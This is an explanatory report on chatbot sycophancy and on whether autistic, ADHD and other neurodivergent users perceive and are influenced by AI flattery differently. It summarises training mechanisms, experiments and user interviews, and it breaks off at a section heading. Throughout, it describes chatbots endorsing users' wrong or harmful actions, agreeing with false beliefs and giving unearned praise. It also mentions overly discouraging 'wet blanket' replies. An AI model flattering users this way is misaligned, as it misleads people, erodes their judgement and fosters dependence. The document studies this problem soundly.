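# How neurodivergent people understand chatbots, and whether AI flattery affects them differently

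## What do neurodivergence, mental models and AI flattery mean?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to agree with users and praise them more than the facts warrant, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Autistic people, people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and other neurodivergent people may interpret flattering replies differently from other users, and the replies may affect them differently. No known experiment has compared how neurodivergent and neurotypical people respond to the same flattering chatbot, so the evidence has to come from interviews, trait questionnaires, psychology experiments with human partners and tests of the AI models.

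### Neurodivergence, diagnosis and trait scores

A neurodivergent person thinks, attends or communicates in ways that differ markedly from the majority's. Common examples are autism, ADHD and dyslexia. People who are not neurodivergent are called neurotypical. The American autism-rights activist Kassiane Asasumasu is generally credited with coining "neurodivergent". The term is loosely defined. Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, include social anxiety, and cite an estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of the world's population is neurodivergent.

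The World Health Organization's factsheet *Autism* (2025) describes autism as a diverse group of conditions in the development of the brain. They involve some difficulty with social interaction and communication, and characteristics such as a focus on details, trouble switching activities and unusual reactions to sensations. About 1 person in 127 was autistic in 2021. Some autistic people live independently, while others need lifelong care. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *ADHD in Adults*, people with ADHD have lasting trouble with inattention, with hyperactivity and impulsiveness, or with both, and this causes them problems in more than one part of their lives, for instance both at home and at work. Adults qualify for the diagnosis only if symptoms appeared before the age of 12. Many people are autistic and also have ADHD.

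Studies find their participants in different ways, which affects what their results can show. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement. In *Predicting the diagnosis of autism in adults using the Autism-Spectrum Quotient*, Ashwood, Gillan and colleagues (2016) describe how staff at one London clinic assess a person for autism. They interview a parent or carer about the person's early development, observe the person in a structured session, or do both. A team of specialists then agrees on a conclusion.

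Other studies accept people who identify themselves as autistic. *Examining an integrated path model of psychological and sociocultural predictors of camouflaging*, a survey of 225 autistic adults, did so because some people face barriers to a professional diagnosis, or go unnoticed because they mask, meaning that they hide autistic traits to fit in. It also cited earlier research that found no significant difference between diagnosed and self-identified participants in self-reported traits or experience of stigma. The drawback is that researchers cannot tell exactly who is in the group. *Characteristics and primary care experiences of people who self-report as autistic* explains that it mixes people with a diagnosis, people who would get one if a clinic assessed them, and people who would not.

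Much research uses only a questionnaire score, rather than diagnosis or identity. Autistic traits are characteristics common in autism that everyone has to some degree, and the best-known measure is the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, or AQ. It has 50 statements about social skill, communication, imagination, attention to detail and switching attention. Respondents mark each one on a four-step scale from "definitely agree" to "definitely disagree", but the scoring counts only whether they agree or disagree. For example, they get a point for agreeing with "I often notice small sounds when others do not" and a point for disagreeing with "I prefer to do things with others rather than on my own". Totals range from 0 to 50.

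*Threat discrimination of real-world social interactions in schizotypal traits* reports that 80 per cent of diagnosed participants reached the common cut-off of 32, compared with only 2 per cent of undiagnosed ones. The test separates diagnosed people from the general public fairly well, but it does much worse among people who already have reason to think they are autistic. Ashwood and colleagues studied 476 adults whom doctors had referred for assessment, 73 per cent of whom turned out to be autistic. In this group, a score of 32 or more predicted the diagnosis no better than chance. On the ten-item short form, those who received a diagnosis averaged 7.26 and those who did not averaged 6.85. When the researchers entered the autism diagnosis and six other conditions into one statistical model, only generalised anxiety disorder predicted the short-form score.

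High scorers and diagnosed people can also behave differently. Banker, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Phenotypical divergence between self-reported and clinically ascertained autism*, matched 56 diagnosed adults with 56 people from an online panel who had scored high on a similar questionnaire. The two groups reported the same level of autistic traits, but the online group had more social anxiety. Both groups then played a bargaining game against two teams, one of which raised its offers whenever the player rejected an offer. The online high scorers judged their influence over each team about as accurately as low scorers did, while the diagnosed participants were less accurate. Findings about people with high trait scores therefore may not apply to autistic people, though summaries often treat the two groups as the same.

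The wording of such questionnaires also affects scores. In *Specificity, contexts, and reference groups matter when assessing autistic traits*, Gernsbacher, Stevenson and Dern (2017) changed "I like being around other people" to specify autistic or non-autistic people. Autistic participants reported fewer autistic traits when asked about being with other autistic people, and more when asked about being with non-autistic people. Trait scores therefore partly reflect the fit between a person and the people around them.

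### Theory of mind and mental models

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person thinks, feels or intends. Someone who hears a colleague say "great presentation" uses it to judge whether the colleague means it, is being sarcastic or wants a favour. Many researchers believe that autistic people find this harder on average. Banker and colleagues offer this difficulty as one explanation of their bargaining result, since noticing that a team responds to refusals requires some idea of what the team wants. Another explanation they offer is that the diagnosed players had trouble perceiving which actions were open to them.

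We can infer little about any one person from an average of this kind. Suppose the autistic group scores, on average, one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) below the non-autistic group on a test of theory of mind. That would be a large gap by the standards of psychology. If both groups' scores follow the normal bell curve with equal spread, a randomly chosen autistic person will still score higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic person about one time in four.

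A chatbot is an unusual thing to apply theory of mind to. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a human flatterer has a goal, such as a promotion or a sale, whereas a chatbot's flattery comes from its training data and the objectives its developers chose. Asking what the flatterer wants is therefore sensible with a colleague but doubtful with a chatbot. The user instead needs a good mental model, a working idea of what the chatbot is, why it says what it says and when to believe it. A student who thinks the chatbot has compared her essay with thousands of others will take "this is excellent" as a verdict, but she will learn very little from it if she thinks the chatbot produces the kind of reply people tend to rate highly.

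### How training can reward agreement

The second student is closer to the truth. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to estimate how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. To answer a message, it calculates these probabilities, picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Everything in the conversation so far affects the probabilities, including any opinion the user has revealed.

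After this stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains it further. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. Then they have it write its own responses, rate these with a set of reward signals, and adjust it to make higher-rated responses more likely. This process is called preference training when the ratings reflect people's preferences, either directly or through reward models used in place of people.

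A reward model learns from comparisons. Raters see two answers, A and B, and choose one, and the reward model gives each answer a number r such that the chance of a rater choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A's number is one point higher, raters should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows the effect of optimising for such numbers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's number and β is how strongly the developers optimise for it, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

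Training that rewards agreement changes a model's answers most when the original model had no strong tendency either to agree with the user or to correct them. If the original model agrees with a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, agreeing answers earn one point more than correcting ones, and β is 1, the trained model agrees about 54 per cent of the time. On a fact the original model almost always got right, agreeing with the false belief only 1 per cent of the time, the same training raises that rate to less than 3 per cent.

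Reward models do sometimes score agreeing answers higher than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user had suggested something false. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Selecting the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

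Human ratings of chatbot answers are just as mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose, though raters also favoured truthful answers. A newer analysis at Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, qualifies that result. It graded answers from three large sets of ratings and found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often widest where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters in one dataset favoured the agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured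 the less agreeable one.

Raters' preference for agreement is mostly small and depends on who is rating what, so the popular account that chatbots flatter because people reward flattery is too simple. Training can still amplify that preference. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become noticeably more sycophantic. The company thought a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had limited sycophancy.

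### What counts as flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user beyond what the facts or good advice warrant. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that he has just told off a colleague in front of the whole team for saying it was Canberra, and that he wonders whether he handled it well. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with his false claim about the capital, endorse his doubtful behaviour by saying he was right to speak up in front of everyone, and praise him by saying that few people have such a sharp mind for facts.

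These can occur separately. The chatbot could have corrected him about Canberra and still applauded the telling-off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users' actions, perspectives and self-image. It notes that this can occur even when a model rejects what the user claims, so a test that only counts factual errors would miss it. From here on, "flattery" means the part of sycophancy that consists of unearned praise and validation of the user.

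The word "unearned" is essential to that definition. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score only praise that exceeds what the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability justify. Warm congratulations for solving a simple sum would be excessive for an engineer but not for a five-year-old. Validation can also be earned. If an autistic woman suspects that her manager's email was ambiguous, and it was, a chatbot that tells her so is not flattering her.

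### Receiving, recognising and being moved

To ask whether someone is "susceptible to flattery" is to ask several things at once, and it helps to take them in order.

The amount of flattery a user receives depends heavily on what the conversation is about. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9 per cent of the responses that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to moral reasoning, against 1.3 per cent in economics and 0.3 per cent in chemistry. The amount also depends on what the chatbot has stored about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Two people with identical psychology will therefore receive different amounts of flattery if one asks for help with chemistry homework and the other, with stored memories switched on, asks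 who was in the wrong in a family quarrel.

Another question is whether users recognise that the praise is unearned. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many ChatGPT users did, and they called the gushing opening lines an irritation that got in the way of the answer. But Du and colleagues cite studies in which people warmed to a computer's flattery even when they recognised it as insincere.

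The remaining question is how much the flattery changes the user's beliefs, choices or reliance on the chatbot. Differential susceptibility means that the same flattery changes these more in one group than in another. A group that encounters more sycophancy in daily life could suffer more from it without being more susceptible in this sense.

### Three rival predictions

One view is that flattery influences neurodivergent users more than other users. For autistic people, the argument is based on theory of mind. If recognizing flattery requires guessing the speaker's motive, and autistic people find such guesses harder, they will take more compliments as sincere. For people with ADHD, the argument might be based on a symptom listed by the National Institute of Mental Health, choosing immediate rewards over later ones, since praise is immediate and the consequences of a bad decision come later.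 Isolation might also make flattery more influential. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, found that some participants valued a chatbot's agreeableness, often because they lacked comparable support from other people. The same could be true of isolated neurodivergent people, but the study was not designed to test this.

There is also a reasonable argument for the opposite prediction, that neurodivergent people are less affected by flattery. Flattery from a chatbot works because people want to think well of themselves and tend to treat computers as social partners. Someone who cares less about social approval, or who judges a statement more by its content than its warmth, should therefore be less swayed by it. People who have experienced years of insincere kindness may also have learned to distrust it. This argument has not yet been tested, and it is hard to reconcile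 with the theory-of-mind argument, because the same person could be both poor at guessing motives and indifferent to praise.

The remaining view is that neurodivergence makes no difference of its own once researchers account for chatbot use, loneliness and anxiety. The trait questionnaires give this view some support, because if high AQ scorers proved easier to flatter, the cause might be the anxiety that Ashwood and colleagues found behind the scores in their clinic. Researchers who count social anxiety as a form of neurodivergence, as Carik and colleagues do, could not ask whether such anxiety, rather than neurodivergence, was the cause.

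However, if living among people who misunderstand them makes autistic people lonelier, and loneliness makes praise more persuasive, then adjusting for loneliness removes part of the effect being studied. A study could correctly report no difference between equally lonely autistic and non-autistic people, even if flattering chatbots convince autistic users more on average. The results could also differ between autism and ADHD.

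## What does AI flattery do to users in general?

People responded to flattery from computers long before computers could hold a conversation. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer that gave each person sincere praise, insincere praise or generic remarks. The people who got insincere praise knew it had nothing to do with how well they had done, but they still reported better moods than the people who got generic remarks, and rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer more highly. Sincere praise had much the same effects.

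The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could detect only large effects. It measured moods and opinions rather than decisions. Recent experiments are far larger, and some measure what people intend to do after a chatbot has taken their side.

### How often chatbots side with users

Myra Cheng and five colleagues ran three such experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, endorse something the user has done or plans to do.

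The models answered 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. They also answered 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the example of someone who had left rubbish in a park with no bins.

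The models endorsed the user's action in 51 per cent of the forum cases and 47 per cent of the harmful ones. On general advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. Over the whole test, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The 49 per cent appears to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate on the forum posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If the 48 per cent is also a gap in percentage points, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87 per cent of the general advice cases.

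These rates leave out the many replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that the models were still sycophantic when the researchers also counted implicit approval.

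### What one conversation does

The three experiments involved 2,405 adults in the United States. The researchers preregistered them, meaning that they recorded their planned analyses in advance.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. In each, voters had ruled against the original poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the voters. The reply's tone was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

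Another experiment, with 801 people, reused the neutral-toned replies. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. An AI had written all the replies.

In the last experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some participants had a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial products do, and the rest had one that did not endorse them. The researchers steered participants towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing them.

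The table shows how much difference the endorsing replies made, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Wish to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, two tones | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" adviser | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smallest in the live chat, where people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew far more about the conflict than any reply could tell them. The live chat is also the best baseline because it is the closest of the three to ordinary use. In it, the endorsing chatbot left people feeling 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Judging by the published margin of error, the first effect was about 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores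 follow a bell curve, then about two times in three, someone who had talked to the endorsing chatbot would feel more in the right than someone who had talked to the other one.

The endorsing replies also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person. Of those who had received endorsement, 50 per cent did so, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat and the experiment on tone, they also trusted the endorsing chatbot's competence 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more.

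The researchers compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, so the effect of flattery alone may be smaller.

### Which traits changed the effect

Cheng's team tested whether the effects depended on demographics, personality or attitudes to AI. In the experiment on tone, endorsement increased people's sense of being in the right more if they had favourable attitudes to AI. In the experiment with "human" and "AI" advisers, endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. No trait significantly changed how far endorsement raised trust or the wish to return. Gender, agreeableness and use of AI did predict some of those ratings, but if agreeable people, for example, rate every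 chatbot higher, that does not make them more susceptible to a sycophantic one.

The researchers concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. But their paper does not mention neurodivergence, and a small group that responds differently may not show up in an average. If autistic people took part in proportion to the World Health Organization's figure of 1 in 127, there were about 19 of them across the three experiments. Even if endorsement had no effect on the autistic people in the live chat, that would have changed the average rise of 1.03 points by less than a hundredth of a point.

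There would have been more neurodivergent people overall, perhaps 360 to 480 if they make up 15 to 20 per cent of the population. But that category combines conditions that could affect the result in opposite directions.

### What three weeks of agreement do

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot for comparison and followed people for longer. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. All the chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. For the neutral chatbot, the model revised each reply to remove any leftover praise or validation.

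The longest study assigned 1,364 American adults to use a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm.

By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than among people who used the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 points against 5.70 (0.20 standard deviations). An effect of that size is hard to see in any one person. A user of the sycophantic chatbot would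 be less satisfied than a user of the neutral one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result needs repeating.

The researchers traced the loss of satisfaction to how well people felt understood by the chatbot compared with other people. Those who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points. This narrowing statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

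Several feared effects did not appear. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as those with the neutral one, showed as much intellectual humility, and did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person. They did not become more certain of their views than people with the neutral chatbot, although they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did.

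These results suggest that Cheng's team was partly measuring the effect of disagreement, although the comparison is indirect because the two teams measured different outcomes. This possibility still matters for any future test of neurodivergent users, because a group that reacted unusually strongly to criticism could appear unusually susceptible to praise.

Many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, even after trying others. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, whereas an even split would have been 33 per cent. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

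In the three-week study, the main results did not depend on how strong people's social networks were, how agreeable they were or how much they had trusted AI advice beforehand. This counts somewhat against the idea that isolation makes flattery more influential. However, people can have many friends and relatives and still feel that none of them understands them. If the harm comes from comparing the chatbot with other people, feeling understood may matter more than the size of one's network. Ibrahim and colleagues did not examine neurodivergence.

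### Noticing flattery

Outside the laboratory, many users complain about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Because the search targeted people already discussing the subject, the results show how users notice flattery but not how many do.

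Users spotted flattery most easily through stock phrases, such as an opening line that called the question beautiful or phenomenal. Others tested for it. One gave ChatGPT weak business ideas to see whether it would object, and it supported them all. Some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or asked a question again with a different slant and saw the answer reverse.

Users who noticed the flattery tried to work around it. Roughly 8 per cent of the discussion concerned custom instructions, such as ones telling the chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning. One user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of mentioning that a banana had made you feel unwell, so that the chatbot could not infer which answer you wanted. Others trained themselves to skip the compliments, switched to another product or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

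The researchers estimated from rough word counts that about 9.5 per cent of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while about 10 per cent was positive about it or similar behaviour. Some people with trauma, poor mental health or little support from others valued the validation, and some reported that it helped them manage autistic meltdowns (episodes of overwhelming distress). We can't tell from these accounts how flattery affects autistic people's judgement, and soothing words during a meltdown may not be flattery.

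### Why noticing may not be enough

Someone can recognise flattery and still be influenced by it, as the participants in the 1997 experiment were. The marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied how this happens with advertising. According to their university, HKUST in Hong Kong, they gave 55 students a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. They recorded the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, then questioned them again three days later. The American Marketing Association's summary says the research shows that compliments make people feel better about themselves and the store even when they know the compliments are insincere. On this account, the pleasant reaction is immediate and effortless. Thinking about the flatterer's motive then corrects the considered opinion but leaves much of the first reaction in place.

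Familiarity with computers may not protect people from flattery either. In an earlier experiment that Johnson and Gardner describe in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (2005), only experienced computer users responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from one another. They tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, and the flattery improved their mood. Most people the researchers surveyed expected experienced users to be less likely to treat a computer like a person. Experience with computers two decades ago is a poor guide to experience with chatbots now, but the result is a reason not to assume that technical knowledge protects people.

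Another problem is that the flattery chatbot users notice may not be the part that changes their minds. Reddit users spotted gushing compliments, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone made no significant difference to how far endorsement changed people's judgements. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Someone who skips "what a thoughtful question" will still read the calm explanation of why she was right to stop speaking to her sister.

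Endorsement raised participants' trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like. Similarly, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* cites an experiment in which people found a chatbot inauthentic and trusted it less when it was both friendly and agreeable. Participants who thought an AI had written their advice trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but endorsement changed both groups' judgements by about the same amount.

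Even a user who notices the endorsement has to work out how much to discount it. Suppose a chatbot tells 90 per cent of people who were in the right that they were right, and tells 51 per cent of people who were in the wrong the same thing, as the models did with the forum posts. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to have been right or wrong should raise her estimate that she was right from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent if the chatbot agrees with her. Few people know these rates for the chatbot they use, so they could easily discount its endorsement too little or too much.

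Even if a user discounts the chatbot's verdict, she still doesn't hear the objection that a better adviser would have raised. Cheng's team found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

### How much current chatbots flatter

The best-known case of excessive flattery is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began withdrawing on 28 April 2025. According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, the company promised to change its training and do more testing with users before release.

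OpenAI's sycophancy scores fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a test that used prepared conversations, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table of published results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. The GPT-5 models date from 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

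In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 below its more capable Opus and Mythos models on overall alignment. Alignment covers many other behaviours, so the ranking doesn't establish that those models flatter less.

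Sycophancy also varies widely by topic. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, gave praise in proportion to merit and was frank about unwelcome facts. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

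These company figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies' chatbots. They also measure how much flattery users receive, which can fall without users becoming less susceptible to it. The rate for relationships is especially relevant because Cheng's team found that endorsement changed users' judgement in conflicts with other people.

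## How do neurodivergent people describe the chatbots they use?

In one of the experiments by Cheng's team, an adviser's endorsement changed people's judgement more if they thought the adviser was objective. How people think of a chatbot may therefore affect how much its flattery influences them. Researchers have mostly asked neurodivergent people what they use chatbots for, rather than what they think a chatbot is, so we have to infer their views from the reasons they give for trusting or distrusting chatbots. Five views recur in forum posts, interviews and surveys: a chatbot is an objective source, a listener that can't be offended, a translator, a mind like one's own, or a program built to agree. The same person may hold more than one.

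### An objective source without social motives

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 autistic workers for *It's the only thing I can trust*. All of them had struggled to get instructions clear enough to act on and had met with disapproval when they asked for more detail. One said her questions made it look as if she needed "more hand-holding", when she only needed better descriptions. Five felt they had nobody to turn to for advice about communication at work. Relatives were not always safer to ask. One woman called her mother's reactions "50/50 dangerous", and another had stopped consulting her husband because his advice hurt.

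The researchers then had each participant discuss their own workplace problems with two advisers, in text chats of up to ten minutes. One adviser was GPT-4 and the other was a graduate student posing as a chatbot. The researchers told participants that both were automated, so that they would feel free to criticise them.

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. On seven-point scales, they rated GPT-4 at 5.75 for helpfulness and 6.05 for how well it understood them, compared with 4.2 and 4.75 for the student. Speed and length don't explain the preference. For the last five participants, the researchers delayed GPT-4's replies to match the student's pace and kept them to a similar length, and the gap in helpfulness ratings was even wider (5.67 against 3.44).

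The form of GPT-4's answers may explain why participants preferred it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues*, GPT-4 gave black-and-white answers, usually in bullet points, while the student often asked what the person wanted to do and why. Most participants did not want that back-and-forth. A belief that only GPT-4 was free of human motives can't explain the preference, because participants thought both advisers were machines.

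But GPT-4 asked no questions, so it had to guess about its users. A counsellor and job coach who specialises in neurodivergent workers read the transcripts and objected that GPT-4 made ungrounded assumptions, including that the user was neurotypical. When one participant asked how to make friends, it suggested walking up to people and talking to them, which many autistic people would find very uncomfortable. This was only one specialist's view, and the researchers did not check whose advice helped participants once they were back at work.

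The remark that gave the paper its title is also weaker evidence than it seems that the participant believed the chatbot was objective. The participant trusted it because "not every company or business is inclusive", and so was comparing it with employers. The researchers had asked participants to assume that nothing they typed would get back to their workplace. *NeuroBridge* (2025), a paper about helping neurotypical people understand autistic people, gives convenience, neutrality and privacy as the reasons for the preference, and only neutrality concerns whether the advice is fair.

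Some people rely on a chatbot to tell them what is true. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit, X and Tumblr posts from between January 2023 and September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used another OpenAI model to discard irrelevant posts, which left 3,984. One researcher then labelled what self-identified autistic users said about benefits and risks. One user who suspected "subtle gaslighting" (being manipulated into doubting their own perceptions) turned to ChatGPT for help to "distinguish reality from distortion".

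This user is right that ChatGPT has no stake in the quarrel and won't gossip or take the other person's side out of loyalty. That doesn't make its verdict impartial, because training can bias its answers in the user's favour even without a motive. Its answer also depends only on what the user has pasted or described, and someone who asks whether she is being manipulated has already revealed what she suspects. If she is right, hearing so may help her a great deal, but she might have got the same answer if she were wrong.

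*Reimagining Support* (Carik, Izaac and colleagues, 2025) found that autistic adults rated a factual chatbot tone only slightly more useful than warmer ones. It surveyed 200 autistic adults in the United States who experienced negative self-talk, an inner voice of self-doubt and criticism. The researchers recruited them through SPARK, a large American platform for autism research, and accepted both formal diagnoses and self-identification. Asked how a chatbot should talk to them about such thoughts, participants rated a factual tone most useful, at 3.59 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for a friendly tone and about 3.4 for empathetic and encouraging ones.

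Participants disagreed in ways these averages don't show. One thought a machine "should sound like a machine" and found anything else creepy. Another wanted "Brené Brown in chatbot form", after the American author known for her work on vulnerability. Preferring a machine-like tone may not make the first participant harder to flatter, because a warm tone made little difference in Cheng's experiments. Someone who distrusts compliments could still accept being told, in a bullet point, that they did nothing wrong.

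### A listener that cannot be offended or judge

Carik and colleagues had earlier studied how people in neurodivergent communities on Reddit discuss chatbots. They searched 61 communities for posts from November 2022 to January 2024. Only autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia had enough discussion to analyse, so they sampled from the 27 communities devoted to those conditions. They labelled 1,653 posts, comments and replies by hand and identified 20 uses of chatbots. They published paraphrases rather than exact quotations to protect people's privacy.

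An autistic poster preferred ChatGPT to people for advice and comfort because it was free of judgement and jealousy. Another was relieved that it did not misunderstand direct questions. One user in the posts Ma and colleagues collected enjoyed not having to mask, since a chatbot "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Someone overwhelmed at a public swimming pool typed a few words asking for help and found the answer useful.

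Many also wanted to avoid burdening other people. For *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026) interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults recruited through Reddit forums and university mailing lists in the American Midwest. Most were autistic or had ADHD. Others had conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, social anxiety or a learning disorder, and many had more than one condition. Eight used a chatbot in place of a person, in some cases to avoid burdening friends.

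This view of the chatbot leads people to trust that they can say anything to it, as bluntly and as often as they like. They are right about its patience, since it doesn't tire of the tenth question about the same worry. An autistic person who has often been called rude has good reason to value that.

The user may overlook that other people's annoyance is sometimes informative. A friend who winces at a remark may be unfair, or the remark may have been hurtful. A chatbot could also point out the hurt, but someone who came to it for a rest from judgement may not ask. If it then validates everything they did, they may welcome this as a lack of judgement, although the chatbot has judged in their favour.

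Some people go further and conclude that the chatbot cares. One poster in a social anxiety community decided after hours of conversation that the AI really did care about its users. Another said that it cared and listened patiently. An autistic poster who was afraid of talking to people described daily chats with ChatGPT as their only social connection. A person's patience is good evidence of affection, but a chatbot's is poor evidence because being patient takes it no effort.

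The survey of negative self-talk suggests that few autistic adults see chatbots this way. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how helpful it was to discuss their most troubling thought with different listeners. Therapists averaged 3.29, friends or partners 2.79, family 2.29 and AI 2.13. About 36 per cent called AI "not helpful", almost the same proportion as for family. Although 80 per cent said they had no one to talk to about these thoughts, only 17 per cent used AI for mental health support. About three quarters of those who did found it useful.

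Carik and colleagues compared survey participants who used chatbots for mental health support with those who did not. The non-users had one-tenth the odds of giving a chatbot a higher rating as a "talking buddy". Some of them may never have tried one, so their ratings could be guesses. But the gap helps explain why forums give such a different impression from the survey, since people who find a chatbot comforting have more reason to post about it than people who never thought of confiding in one.

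### A translator between autistic and neurotypical ways of speaking

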